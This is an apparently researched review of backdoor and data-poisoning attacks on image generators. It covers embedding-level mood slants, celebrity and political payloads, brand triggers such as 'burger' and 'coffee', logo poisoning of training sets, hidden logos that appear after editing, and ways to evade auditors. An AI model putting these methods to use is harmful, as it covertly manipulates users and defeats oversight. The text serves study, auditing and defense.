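The image of a bald president in a red tie doesn't clearly favor any political figure or party, although Naseh and colleagues present it as an example of propaganda that could. It doesn't depict a particular politician, and American presidents of both parties wear red ties. Their other political payload, a yellow wall behind the president, has no obvious message.

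The experiment shows that an attacker can change how a model draws presidents. To persuade anyone, the change would also have to make viewers think of a real person, party or cause, and then affect what they believe about it. The researchers leave the effect on beliefs to future work. They cite studies in which biased writing assistants shifted people's views, but those assistants produced text, and accepting a suggested sentence is quite different from glancing at a tie in an image.

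Cai and colleagues repeat the propaganda example in their introduction, but in their experiments they classify baldness as a hairstyle and the red tie as an accessory, which seems more accurate.

The nearest thing to a candidate payload comes from Roh, Yuan and Mao (2024), in *FameBias*, a preliminary study that made a model draw famous people in response to the names of jobs. The attacker needs control of the text encoder's output but doesn't have to train anything. When the prompt contains the trigger word, the attacker's code replaces that word's embedding with a mixture:

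$$e_r=\alpha\,e_p+\beta\,e_w$$

Here $e_w$ and $e_p$ are the embeddings of the job and the famous person. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much of each embedding remains, and the researchers gave the person five times the weight of the job.

The experiment paired ten jobs with eight people, including Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Narendra Modi, on Stable Diffusion v2. Each pair was prompted with three phrasings and four images per phrasing, for 960 images in total. LLaVA recognized the famous person in 53% of the images and the job in 65%. These were counted separately, so the share of images in which it recognized both could be anywhere from 18% to 53%.

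The two goals often conflicted. LLaVA recognized Modi in all 12 images for "doctor" but didn't recognize a doctor in any of them. Harris rarely appeared, and Shakira, the only target who wasn't a politician, almost never did. Some of these failures may be LLaVA's recognition errors, though. In a follow-up with an adjusted attack, human raters consistently recognized Shakira in nine images, but LLaVA didn't recognize her in any of them.

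*FameBias* also provides a counterexample to the stealth argument. "Photo of a chef" doesn't specify who the chef is, so a picture of Trump in a chef's hat matches the prompt, but almost any American user would notice him immediately. A payload clearly about a politician has to be recognizable to have much political effect, and that makes it easier to report. An attacker might get around this with a weak resemblance or with symbols that only some viewers know, but Roh and colleagues didn't test either method or measure whether their images changed anyone's opinion.

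Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 don't seem to target parties or ideologies much more than earlier ones did. Anyone who builds or looks for such a payload will have to deal with the slant that clean models already have. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion v1.5 and FLUX.1 on prompts for people with various political labels and found that both models drew mostly men, except for "democratic" in Stable Diffusion. Some prompts for a communist or a terrorist produced overweight people in up to half of the images, while the prompt for a Democrat produced none. More than 90% of the "terrorist" images showed people who looked Middle Eastern.

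Ordinary, apolitical words can also change who appears in a clean model's images. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* reports that in Stable Diffusion v1.5, "thoughtful" makes the person more likely to be a man and "friendly" makes the person more likely to be a woman. An auditor who finds such an effect may therefore have found a stereotype that nobody planted. If the original developer did plant a bias before releasing the model, there may be no clean copy to compare it with.

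## Shifts of mood and culture with no fixed visible mark

An auditor can have a program count the images that contain a named object, such as a red tie or a top hat. A gloomy slant is harder to count because it can look different in every picture. A woman might frown, a dog's ears might droop, or a street might look more worn.

Some tools, such as *EmoFeedback²* (2025), openly let the user set an image's mood. For the prompt "Person sitting on storefront ledge, looking up", a more pleasant setting turns a grave face into a laughing one, brightens the light and makes the city more colorful. For a skeleton in a hooded cape, it makes the skull look amused. An attacker could make the same kind of change without telling the user.

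### One direction for many prompts

*Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), describes such an attack. The attack modifies the prompt's embedding after the text encoder produces it, without changing the prompt or the generator's weights.

The researchers first had GPT-4 write 200 neutral captions about people and then add adjectives to make each one negative. In one example, a group of friends having a picnic became "unruly", the picnic "chaotic" and the park "untidy". They ran both versions of every caption through the text encoder and averaged the differences:

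$$v_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(v_i^{\text{bias}}-v_i^{\text{neutral}}\right)$$

Here $v_i^{\text{neutral}}$ and $v_i^{\text{bias}}$ are the embeddings of the two versions of caption $i$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. Each difference contains a detail specific to its caption, such as unruly friends, and a component that all the negative versions share. Averaging mostly cancels the specific details, leaving a direction in embedding space that means roughly "more negative". When the researchers let GPT-4 rewrite the captions freely, the average also included changes in sentence structure, and the images came out distorted.

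Adding the same direction to every prompt changes some images too much and others too little. The researchers therefore trained a small network, $m$, to adjust it:

$$\tilde v=v_{\text{user}}+m(v_{\text{user}})\odot v_{\text{diff}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries, so $m$ sets how much of each part of the direction applies to a given prompt. It was trained on the same 200 pairs to reproduce each caption's own difference from the average one.

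When a user types "A young woman standing on a tennis court holding a racquet", the text encoder produces the usual embedding. The small network averages the embedding across its rows and columns and uses the averages to scale the negative direction. The program adds the scaled direction to the embedding, and the unmodified denoiser generates the image from the result. In the researchers' example, made with SDXL, the clean image shows the woman looking calmly ahead with her racket upright. In the negative version, she squints and points the racket forward aggressively, and in the positive version she smiles. All three pictures match the prompt, and a log of the user's input would contain nothing unusual.

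### How much the mood changes

To measure the effect, the researchers used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate a clean and a slanted image for each of 1,000 captions about people, with the same starting noise for both. They then used LLaVA to list the differences between the images in each pair and classify the slanted one as more positive, more negative or similar in mood. LLaVA classified it as more negative in 80.2% of the pairs, compared with 14.4% without the attack.

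The 14.4% reflects LLaVA's errors, not the share of clean images that look gloomy. It comes from a control test in which LLaVA compared two copies of the same picture. The correct answer was always "similar", but LLaVA gave it only 78.9% of the time. The 80.2% means that LLaVA judged about four in five slanted images at least slightly gloomier than their clean counterparts. It judged another 12.8% more positive.

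The small network had trained only on captions about people, but the attack worked even better on animals and scenery:

| Model and subject | "More negative", two identical images | "More negative", clean and slanted image |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, people | 14.4% | 80.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, animals | 9.2% | 95.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, scenery | 8.1% | 89.2% |
| SDXL, people | 1.7% | 35.1% |
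| SDXL, animals | 2.7% | 96.4% |
| SDXL, scenery | 1.4% | 92.2% |

The weak result is for people on SDXL, where LLaVA judged 33.4% of the negatively slanted images more positive, almost as many as it judged more negative. The researchers suggest that SDXL makes cheerful pictures by default, because LLaVA answered "more positive" for 46.9% of the pairs of identical images. But identical images can't differ in mood, so LLaVA may have rated the mood of the picture instead of comparing the two. If so, SDXL may well lean cheerful, but the test isn't measuring the difference in mood between images, as it was meant to.

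The attack also worked on Muse, a generator that doesn't use diffusion, where the share of images judged more negative rose from 10.8% to 91.2%. On a version of FLUX, the share rose from 8.0% to 65.4%, though LLaVA judged another 34.4% more positive.

A deployer would see almost no sign of the backdoor in the usual measures. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the CLIP score between image and prompt went from 0.3633 to 0.3637, and FID from 39.30 to 39.14.

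Two methods for removing bias also made little difference. LLaVA still judged 78.2% of images more negative after one method and 79.6% after the other. The second figure is weak evidence about the attack, because that method lowered the CLIP score from 0.364 to 0.139, meaning the images barely matched their prompts. According to the researchers, the methods failed because they correct the influence of particular words, whereas the slant affects the whole sentence. A defense designed for mood might work better.

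All of these measurements concern mood. For culture and religion, the researchers show only sample images, such as a person worshipping in a room, so it is unclear how often those slants appear or how well they fit different prompts. A mood slant can also change other details. In one negative SDXL image of people eating cake, the person in the center became older and had graying hair.

### Clean models have moods too

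Researchers disagree about whether clean models lean gloomy or cheerful.

In *Generating Fearful Images*, Mehta and Buntain (2024) compared the emotions in 10,000 prompts from Stable Diffusion users with the emotions that the resulting images evoked. Among prompts that did not express fear, nearly 40% of the images evoked it anyway. For anger, sadness, disgust and surprise, the equivalent figures were below 10%. Fear also came first in smaller tests of SDXL and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. However, the classifier that labeled the images had no neutral category, so it had to assign an emotion even to images with hardly any.

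Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite in a model tuned toward images that people tend to like. They asked several generators for happy, sad, angry and fearful faces and used BLIP to score how well each face showed the requested emotion. The tuned model, DanceFlux, scored 0.61 for happy faces but 0.36 for sad ones and 0.27 for angry ones. Flux Dev, the model it was based on, scored about 0.5 for all of them. The programs that developers use to score images during such tuning may be part of the reason. When Guo and colleagues gave one of these programs a prompt for an angry face, along with an angry and a happy version, it scored the angry one higher only 19% of the time.

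The two findings can both be true. DanceFlux is not one of the models that Mehta and Buntain tested, and prompts from Stable Diffusion users may describe quite different scenes from those in a set of prompts about faces. But Mehta and Buntain report that SDXL leans toward fear, while Huang and colleagues report that it leans toward cheerfulness. An auditor therefore can't rely on a published figure for a model's mood, and has to use the same judge to assess both the clean and the suspect model.

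*Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) showed that a single look-alike letter from another script can bring out cultural stereotypes in a model that nobody has tampered with. A change in the scene when a Cyrillic o replaces a Latin one is therefore not proof of a backdoor.

### What 24 people noticed

Huang and colleagues also showed pairs of clean and slanted images to 24 people, 20 pairs each, in random order. The participants first said which image was more likely to contain an implanted bias, then which one better reflected a particular slant. They could also answer "Not Sure". The researchers compared three ways of making images negative:

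| Method | Suspected the slanted image | Suspected the clean image | Slanted image more negative | Clean image more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives added to the prompt | 57.5% | 22.5% | 75.5% | 17.5% |
| Same direction for every prompt | 47.5% | 25.0% | 72.8% | 20.6% |
| Direction adjusted to each prompt | 35.8% | 35.7% | 67.3% | 8.9% |

With the full attack, people suspected the clean image as often as the slanted one, as they would if guessing. The small network made the images much less suspicious to people and only slightly less negative in LLaVA's judgment, from 82.2% to 80.2%.

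Adding adjectives to the prompt was the most effective method, at 89.1% as measured with LLaVA, but also the easiest to spot. This baseline crudely put adjectives in front of as many nouns as possible, and a more careful rewriter might do better. In *RAt*, Kou, Pei and colleagues studied how a service that offers to improve users' prompts could covertly add a bias that way.

In the paper's study, people asked about mood picked the slanted image 67.3% of the time and the clean one only 8.9%, so 88% of those who made a choice got it right. This doesn't support the paper's claim that its attack produces "imperceptibly biased content". People could see the difference, but they didn't take it as a sign of tampering. That gives an attacker a real advantage, though it would probably shrink if users knew to look for a gloomy slant.

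The equal suspicion rates are also less certain than they look. The study covered 480 pairs. Even if all of them had tested the full attack, the gap of 0.1 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points. The true margin is wider because each person judged many pairs.

A real user sees one image without a clean version beside it, which makes the slant harder to notice than in the study. But because the attack affects every prompt, someone who uses the model for weeks might notice that nobody in their pictures ever smiles. The researchers didn't test either situation.

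An auditor with a clean copy has a much easier job than the participants did. The auditor can fix the starting noise, and the researchers used a generation method with no other randomness, so two untampered copies should produce practically the same picture. If one draws a calm woman and the other an aggressive one, the auditor can tell that the two systems differ without measuring mood.

Inspecting the code can also reveal the added network, since a standard generator has no such network between the text encoder and the denoiser, but people may still overlook it. Briglia and colleagues hid a similar direction in model code, and 13 of their 14 reviewers missed it even after a warning. An automatic comparison with the official code would be more reliable, but users of a hosted service can't inspect its code.

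### A dial for the strength

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating and Mitigating Generative Model Biases without Retraining*, also move embeddings along a direction, but they let the attacker set how far. They collected captions that mention a target, such as a cat, and averaged their embeddings to get a central point, $c_B$. When a prompt contains a trigger, its embedding $X$ moves toward that point:

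$$\bar X=X+S\,(c_B-X)$$

The number $S$ is the strength. At 0 nothing happens, and at 1 the embedding becomes $c_B$ itself. The triggers were four everyday words that add little to a prompt's meaning, each with its own strength. For example, "photo" gave a strength of 0.5 and "view" 1.25. A classifier then decided whether each image showed the original subject or the target:

| Strength | Dog to cat | Bird to plane | Horse to deer | Car to truck |
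|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 14.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 0.75 | 84.8% | 92.9% | 24.9% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 99.9% |

The images don't change evenly with strength, and most of the change happens between 0.5 and 1. The classifier also had only two options, so even strange images were labeled as one or the other. A captioning model's descriptions of the bird-to-plane images at strength 1 mentioned a plane in only 40% of cases.

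Increasing the strength in the formula also makes images match their prompts less well, as Vice and colleagues acknowledge. At strength 1, nothing of the user's prompt remains in the embedding, so prompts for a dog on a beach and a dog in a kitchen both become the same average cat embedding. Huang and colleagues instead keep the user's whole embedding and add to it, which suits a slant that has to fit into any scene.

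When Huang and colleagues used the severity-control method to make images negative, LLaVA rated 59.0% of the results more negative and 40.8% more positive. They argue that a direction based on one word changes only one attribute, while gloom has to be shown differently in different scenes. That's plausible, though they were testing a rival method on a task it wasn't designed for.

Vice and colleagues also used their arithmetic to make a model's images of people more balanced. In 100 clean images for "a picture of a person", a classifier labeled 10% of the people old. Pushing toward "old" raised this to 47%, but a direction chosen for one trait can change others, as with the graying hair in the cake picture. Here, the share of white people also fell from 23% to 15%, and the researchers needed a further adjustment to bring it back to 24%.

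### When the audience is the trigger

The severity attack is clearly a backdoor because the words "photo" and "view" trigger it. The mood attack, in its basic form, has no trigger word and slants the images from every prompt. Users therefore can't avoid it by rewording their prompts, but auditors can test for it without knowing a trigger word.

This changes if the slant reaches only some people. Huang and colleagues imagine a provider that gives positive images to users in developed countries and negative ones to users in developing countries. They also suggest that a service could add the slant only for certain IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections and often reveal a user's rough location. One extra term is enough to describe this:

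$$\tilde v=v_{\text{user}}+g(a)\,m(v_{\text{user}})\odot v_{\text{diff}}$$

Here $a$ is the person or place the request comes from, and $g(a)$ is 1 for the chosen audience and 0 for everyone else. That makes the attack a backdoor triggered by the audience. The researchers didn't build this version, but it would not be technically difficult, since websites already vary their content by location.

*EmoAttack* (2024) uses mood as the trigger instead of the payload. Emotional wording in the prompt makes the model generate disturbing content, while neutral prompts work normally. The attack is therefore somewhat more likely to affect people who are upset, since they are more likely to write that way.

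A backdoor that depends on location defeats most of the tests that work on other backdoors. An auditor outside the chosen region gets the images a clean model would produce, however many prompts they try. Comparing pictures with neighbors doesn't help people inside the region, because their neighbors' pictures have the same slant. To find the backdoor, someone has to send the same prompts from several places and have a judge compare the moods of the images without knowing where each came from.

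A regional difference in images wouldn't prove hidden manipulation, because a provider may openly adapt its images to local users. Downloaded models are easier to check because users in different countries can compare checksums, short codes that change if a file changes at all. With a hosted service, the provider decides which users get slanted images, and it could exempt any account it knows to belong to an auditor.

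## Brands and logos in generated images

A logo is easier to count than a gloomy mood, and it's easier to see who would pay for one. An advertiser could pay the company that provides the generator to put its logo in other people's pictures, or bypass the company and plant the logo in training data. Either would be hard to prove, because image generators draw plenty of brands on their own.

### How often clean models draw brands

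In *What's Pulling the Strings?*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) prompted nine generators for pictures of 30 everyday objects and checked all 79,200 images by hand. Logos appeared most often in images of luxury cars and electronic devices. For nearly every object shown with brands, one brand accounted for more than 73% of the branded images. That brand tended to be the market leader, though its share of the images could differ greatly from its market share.

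These logos count as part of the base rate under the definition used here because nobody seems to have arranged them, though the researchers call them covert advertisements. One generator, TongYiWangXiang, belongs to a Chinese company that was an early stakeholder in the carmaker Xiaopeng, yet it produced Teslas more often than Xiaopeng cars. That suggests the logos came from the training data rather than a business deal.

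The base rate also depends on the model. Nearly all the generators put Apple logos on some laptops, but DALL-E 3 never did, and Midjourney avoided the Lay's brand on bags of chips. Chang and colleagues suspect that DALL-E 3 checks its images for logos before showing them.

Newer image generators draw brands more readily. Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025), in *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, wrote 1,759 prompts for 12 brands and used a model that interprets images to identify which brand, if any, each picture conveyed. The average score was 0.49 for Stable Diffusion v1.4, 0.62 for SDXL and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Nike's score rose from 0.65 to 1.00, while Audi's stayed at about 0.5.

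These scores are a poor guide to everyday use, because about 50 prompts per brand named the brand and the others hinted at it, for example by asking for a German car. The researchers also threw out prompts that didn't produce the brand. The trend is still useful, because an auditor who relied on a base rate from 2023 would probably underestimate how many logos a clean model draws today.

Asking for no brand hardly helps. Chang and colleagues found that adding "without brand" to the prompt didn't reduce the logos much and sometimes produced more of them, possibly because the phrase itself brings up the idea of a brand. Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CIDER*, got slightly better results with phrases such as "no logo". They gave each image a neutrality score:

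$$\text{BNS}=\exp\Big(-0.75\sum_{i}0.9^{\,i-1}s_i\Big)$$

Here $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on are the confidence scores, from 0 to 1, with which Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized each brand in the image, ordered from highest to lowest. An image with no brands scores 100%, an image with one brand recognized with a confidence of 1 scores 47%, and an image with two such brands scores 24%. A Disney-style castle counts as a brand even without a logo.

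Four generators were tested on prompts that named no brand but invited one, such as basketball sneakers beside a bottle of sports drink. Their average scores for avoiding brands ranged from 29.7% to 32.4%. Adding "no logo" to the prompts raised the score of Google's Imagen 4 from 29.7% to 38.8%, but FLUX.1 only rose from 31.8% to 33.7%. The researchers' own method, which has Gemini rewrite the prompt after it spots a brand, raised the scores to between 43.9% and 51.8%, still about what an image with one brand identified with certainty would get. Gemini also did the scoring, so these results may overstate how well the method works.

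### A brand for every burger

Vice and colleagues imagined a fast-food company paying a provider for hidden branding, and they built a backdoor, BAGM, that does this. Three ordinary words trigger it: "burger" produces McDonald's branding, "coffee" produces Starbucks and "drink" produces Coca-Cola. The picture should still show what the user asked for, so a request for coffee produces coffee in a Starbucks cup.

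They made three versions, each in a different part of the generator:

- **Tokenizer:** After the tokenizer has turned the prompt into numbers, a few lines of code look for the number that stands for "burger". They add the numbers for the brand name before or after it, or put them in its place. The model's weights don't change.
- **Text encoder:** The researchers trained the encoder on 250 branded pictures per trigger word, so that "coffee" came to mean something closer to "Starbucks coffee".
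- **Denoiser:** They trained the denoiser on the same kind of pictures, with the plain trigger word as the caption. The encoder's output for "coffee" stays the same, but the denoiser has learned to draw a Starbucks cup when it receives it.

The tokenizer version is the crudest, and Vice and colleagues admit that someone with the right knowledge could easily find it. But a provider paid to promote a brand would most likely choose this version. It needs no training, the provider can switch it off when the contract ends, and users of a hosted service never see the code. Google reportedly used similar hidden prompt rewriting in Gemini, but to add words about ethnicity instead of a brand name.

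The researchers tested each version on three generators, using everyday photo captions that contained a trigger word. They measured success in two ways. In the first, CLIP sorted each image into one of three classes: the brand, the plain object or something else. In the second, BLIP wrote a caption for the image, and the researchers checked whether it named the brand. Here are both rates, with CLIP's first:

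| Generator | Clean model (CLIP only) | Tokenizer | Text encoder | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | about 14% | 47% / 12% | 88% / 39% | 76% / 25% |
| Kandinsky | about 17% | 70% / 20% | 69% / 25% | 60% / 29% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | about 22% | 88% / 34% | 71% / 17% | 67% / 8% |

The paper reports each attack's success rate both as a percentage and as a multiple of the clean model's rate, so the clean rates can be calculated. For example, the text-encoder attack on Stable Diffusion reached 87.87%, or 6.15 times the clean rate, which puts the clean rate at about 14.3%. Eight of the nine multiples give consistent clean rates. The ninth, 2.30 for the tokenizer attack on Stable Diffusion, is probably a misprint for 3.30.

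Two of the nine attacks, the text-encoder and denoiser versions in Stable Diffusion, make the brands more than five times as common. The other seven make them about three to four times as common, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the backdoors make brands more than five times as common is not true of most of the attacks.

The CLIP and BLIP results differ too much for either to be a reliable measure of how many images had a visible logo. For the denoiser attack on DeepFloyd-IF, CLIP classified 67% of the images as the brand, but BLIP's captions named it for only 8%. BLIP can easily describe a branded cup as "a cup of coffee". CLIP had to assign each image to one of three classes, and a color scheme or the shape of a cup may have been enough for it to select the brand. Malarz and colleagues point out that a brand can be recognizable without a logo, as with the Coca-Cola bottle, whose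 shape has its own legal protection. Vice and colleagues acknowledge that some of their images had no discernible logo.

On DeepFloyd-IF, the tokenizer attack beat both attacks that required training. Vice and colleagues conclude that the generator's training data already included pictures labeled with these brands, so the attacker only had to mention the name. If newer models reproduce brands even better, a famous company has little reason to pay for anything more sophisticated than a secret word in the prompt.

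An auditor who thinks of testing burgers can easily confirm a backdoor this strong. With the text-encoder attack on Stable Diffusion, three or four pictures would on average multiply the odds that the model had been tampered with by 100, if the auditor knew how often the brand appears with and without the backdoor. But an advertiser doesn't need its brand in nearly every picture, and Vice and colleagues note that an attacker could choose a lower rate to be more discreet. If the backdoor only doubled the clean rate of 14%, the auditor would need about 68 pictures for the same evidence, and a popular service would still show the brand to many people.

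The usual quality checks wouldn't do much to detect these backdoors. On prompts without a trigger word, the score for how well images match prompts changed by at most 0.04, and with the tokenizer version it didn't change at all. It also wouldn't reveal whether the branding has spread to related prompts, because an image of a cup of tea with a Starbucks logo still matches a prompt for a cup of tea.

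Filtering the training data is no easier. Chang and colleagues built a filter that caught every poisoned picture in two older attacks, including one that swaps dogs and cats, and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary pictures. They then trained a model to draw Pepsi when a prompt mentioned cola. The filter couldn't pick out the poisoned pictures because their captions were true, since Pepsi is a cola. For the same reason, caption checks miss the pictures of dark-skinned doctors that Naseh and colleagues planted.

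It is also hard to remove the brand from the finished model without side effects. When Malarz and colleagues used ESD, a standard concept-erasure method, to remove a logo, the logo disappeared but the whole picture changed. A deployer who still wants to offer pictures of sneakers needs a more precise method.

### Logos that need no trigger

BAGM affects only people who mention burgers, coffee or drinks. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) made a logo appear in pictures of almost anything. The attacker only publishes a set of training pictures, with the logo worked into them and the captions unchanged, and never touches the model.

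They prepared the pictures automatically. First, they taught a copy of SDXL to draw the logo. They then added a little noise to a training picture, prompted this copy to redraw it with the logo, and repeated these steps several times. The logo gradually appeared somewhere it looked natural. Software located that spot, and the model repainted only that part of the original picture and sharpened the details. The result was almost the same picture, with a logo that matched its style. In a black-and-white photo, for example, the logo was also black and white.

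The loss function explains why a model trained on these pictures learns the logo, even though no caption mentions it. The denoiser learns what pictures tend to contain, given their captions. If the logo appears in a share $r$ of the pictures, and it's equally common with captions about giraffes, pizzas and skiers, then for any caption $c$

$$P(\text{logo}\mid c)\approx P(\text{logo})=r$$

No word in the captions predicts the logo, so the model learns it as a general feature of pictures. People who train a generator on an artist's work rely on the same effect. They don't have to describe the style in every caption, because it is in every picture.

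A model that copied its training data perfectly would therefore put the logo in a share $r$ of its images. The real models did so about half as often. Jang and colleagues trained SDXL on 3,000 pictures made with Midjourney, then generated 100 images from new prompts that didn't mention a logo. They measured the logo inclusion rate, which is the share of images in which their detector found the logo. They also tried two versions with a trigger. In one, they put the logo only on pictures of backpacks. In the other, they added "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned pictures, since many users type such phrases anyway.

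| Share of pictures with the logo | No trigger | "backpack" | "4K, high quality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| 5% | not tested | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| 10% | not tested | 61.0% | 51.5% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 78.5% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |

Without a trigger, the attacker has to poison much of the dataset. Putting a logo in 750 pictures, a quarter of the dataset, gave an inclusion rate of only 10.5%. With "backpack" as the trigger, poisoning 5% of the pictures raised the rate to 48.5%. The formula explains this too, because the result for a backpack prompt depends on the share of *backpack* pictures that have the logo, and an attacker can make that share large by poisoning few pictures.

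Someone who scatters pictures around the web therefore has no realistic chance of carrying out the trigger-free attack on a company that trains on billions of images. The more likely victim is a person who downloads a small dataset to fine-tune a model, because whoever uploads that dataset can easily poison all of it. The researchers' second dataset was of this kind, a set of 78 tarot cards that people use to teach a model the cards' style. When all the cards were poisoned, the inclusion rate was 39.7%.

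The rates are approximate because they depend on a detector. According to the supplement to *Silent Branding Attack*, people and GPT-4o confirmed the logo in 85% of the images that the detector counted. If the same share applies to the 45.0% rate, the logo was recognizable in about 38% of images, plus any that the detector missed.

The base rate is less of a problem here than with BAGM. Eight of the logos were invented, so a clean model would have no reason to draw them, and the other six were real logos that SDXL couldn't draw before the attack. But because of this choice, we can't tell from the results how much more often the attack would make a model show a brand such as Apple, which models already draw often.

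Small brands may have more to gain. Chang and colleagues point out that if a provider checks its images for known brands, a completely new logo will probably get through. It would also pass the check of training data.

The person who trains the model could easily miss the logo. Jang and colleagues generated four test images after each pass through the data. When a quarter of the pictures were poisoned, the logo first appeared in these images after 28 passes on average, compared with about 10 when all were poisoned. The poisoning also barely affected how well fine-tuning worked. The CLIP score fell from 0.314 to 0.313 on the Midjourney pictures, and similarity to the tarot style fell from 0.880 to 0.872.

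### Other models, and models trained on the outputs

The attack isn't tied to one generator, because the logo is physically in the pictures. With every picture poisoned, these were the inclusion rates:

| Model | Midjourney pictures | Tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 27.6% | 44.9% |
| SDXL | 45.0% | 39.7% |
| FLUX | 23.9% | 33.9% |

Jang and colleagues warn against comparing the rows because the models have different designs and work at different resolutions, so the results don't show that FLUX resists the attack better. They also report that the logos in FLUX's images were clearer and blended in more naturally, which would suit an advertiser better than a higher rate of smudged logos.

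A logo can also spread to models that never saw the original dataset, because people share generated images and others collect them for training. To simulate this, the researchers fine-tuned a second model on images from a poisoned one. In four trials, the logo inclusion rate fell from 51% in the first model to 43% in the second, from 48% to 41%, from 43% to 35%, and from 18% to 7%.

These losses are surprisingly small. In the earlier test, a dataset with the logo in half of its pictures gave a rate of 25.6%, so a second model trained on a random sample of the first model's output should end up well below 43%. The researchers probably used mainly images that contained the logo, and their description of the training set also suggests this. In practice, people would mix such images with many others, and the logo would probably fade much faster.

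### Who spotted the poisoned pictures

Jang and colleagues also tested whether people would catch the pictures before training. Each participant looked at 25 poisoned pictures and 25 originals, one at a time, and decided whether each was suitable for training a model. The researchers told them beforehand that an attacker might have manipulated some of the pictures. The rejection rate is the share that participants flagged as manipulated:

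| Pictures | Poisoned | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 0.52% | 0.74% |
| Tarot cards | 1.50% | 0.97% |

People were practically no better than chance at spotting the poisoned pictures, even after a warning and even though all 25 had the same logo. GPT-4o, given the same questions, rejected around 6% of the poisoned pictures, close to its rate for the originals. Both people and GPT-4o easily caught pictures from a cruder attack that pasted the logo at a random spot.

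This study offers better evidence of how people notice payloads than most attack papers do. But it tested the training images, not the finished model's output, and participants had no reference logo. When the researchers gave people a reference logo and asked whether it was in a generated image, they usually found it. So the logo is visible, but people have no reason to think it matters. An advertiser may not mind if nobody consciously notices the logo, because people tend to like things they have seen before (the mere-exposure effect).

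The attack has to repeat the same logo across pictures, and this repetition can expose it. A single poisoned picture looks normal, so a filter that checks pictures one by one will pass it. When the researchers showed GPT-4o several pictures together and asked about the set, it detected the recurring logo, and it then consistently found the logo in later pictures.

They give examples of this but no detection rate, and they left a cheaper method for future work because running GPT-4o on long inputs was expensive. Cost would hardly matter for a set of 78 tarot cards. If 25% of 3,000 pictures contained the logo, a random batch of ten would include two or three poisoned pictures on average. If the trigger were "backpack" and 5% of the pictures were poisoned, most random batches would contain one or none. An auditor would then do better to group the pictures by subject first, so that the backpacks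 are in the same batches.

### A logo that appears only after editing

*Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the first picture contains a logo too faint for people to see, so users don't know to throw the picture away. The logo is a shape whose red, green and blue values differ by 2, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, from those of the plain background around it.

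The hidden shape does nothing until the user has the picture edited. Suppose someone asks for a dog and gets one in front of a dark background that hides a Mercedes-Benz star. If they then ask Gemini to show the dog driving a car, the car comes out as a Mercedes. Sun and colleagues explain that such editors regenerate the whole picture even for a small change, so they also process the faint shape and may treat it as something the user wants.

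This works well only under two conditions, the first of which is a plain background. The researchers used Shannon entropy to measure how varied a picture's colors were, with 0 meaning a single flat color. Above a value of about 3, the logo rarely appeared because too much other detail obscured the faint shape. Jang and colleagues needed logos that were visible without standing out, so they instead chose busy pictures and dropped those with large smooth areas, such as snowfields.

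The second condition is that the edit relates to the brand. With the hidden Mercedes star, requests to add a car produced the logo 45% of the time, compared with only 4% for requests to add a bag. This partly helps the attacker, because a Mercedes star looks normal on a car but would look suspicious on a handbag. But it also means most edits won't produce the logo.

An attacker can run a free or cheap image service that secretly adds words to the user's prompt to get a plain composition, then adds the shape to the result. Alternatively, the attacker can distribute a poisoned model that produces such pictures on its own. The poisoned model was harder to build because generators normally ignore such faint patterns or turn them into visible objects. The researchers first trained FLUX to leave large empty backgrounds, then to reproduce a clear version of the logo, which they gradually made fainter.

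They tested four famous logos and two designs of their own, with 100 pairs of prompts for each. Another model judged whether the logo was visible after editing:

| Attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT Image 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image service adds the shape | 52.3% | 36.5% | 44.4% |
| Poisoned model, all successes | 44.2% | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Poisoned model, only if the shape was invisible before editing | 31.2% | 33.2% | 32.2% |

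The poisoned model got the logo into the edited image about as often as the image service did. The paper's headline figure for the poisoned model is lower, at 32.2% against 44.4%, mostly because of cases in which its logo was already visible in the first picture. In the test of the image service, the logo appeared in 2.7% of the edited images without any attack, so the base rate explains very little of the attack's result.

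The rates overestimate what users would encounter because the researchers selected prompts in which the edit was relevant to the logo. The figures for the poisoned model also exclude pictures in which it failed to include the shape. The paper's introduction therefore overstates the result when it says that the attack pollutes 32.2% of edited images.

Sun and colleagues calculated the logos' visibility from a model of human vision and didn't show the pictures to anyone. By that calculation, none of the logos were visible at a difference of 1 or 2, and all of them were at 4 or more. People would plausibly miss a difference of 2, but they might notice the composition. To get a plain background, the image service asks for objects in the corner and "vast empty space", and someone who wanted a crowded market would wonder why the pictures keep coming out mostly empty.

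The attack worked better for the famous logos than for the two invented designs because it depends on what the editor has already learned. Silent Branding would therefore suit a new brand better, since it trains the model on the logo from scratch.

The researchers' defense relies on the plain background. Before editing, one program finds the large smooth areas in the picture and a second model repaints them, which destroys the shape. The defender doesn't need to know which logo to look for. After this step, 87.4% of the edited images from the image-service attack and 92.3% of those from the poisoned model had no logo.

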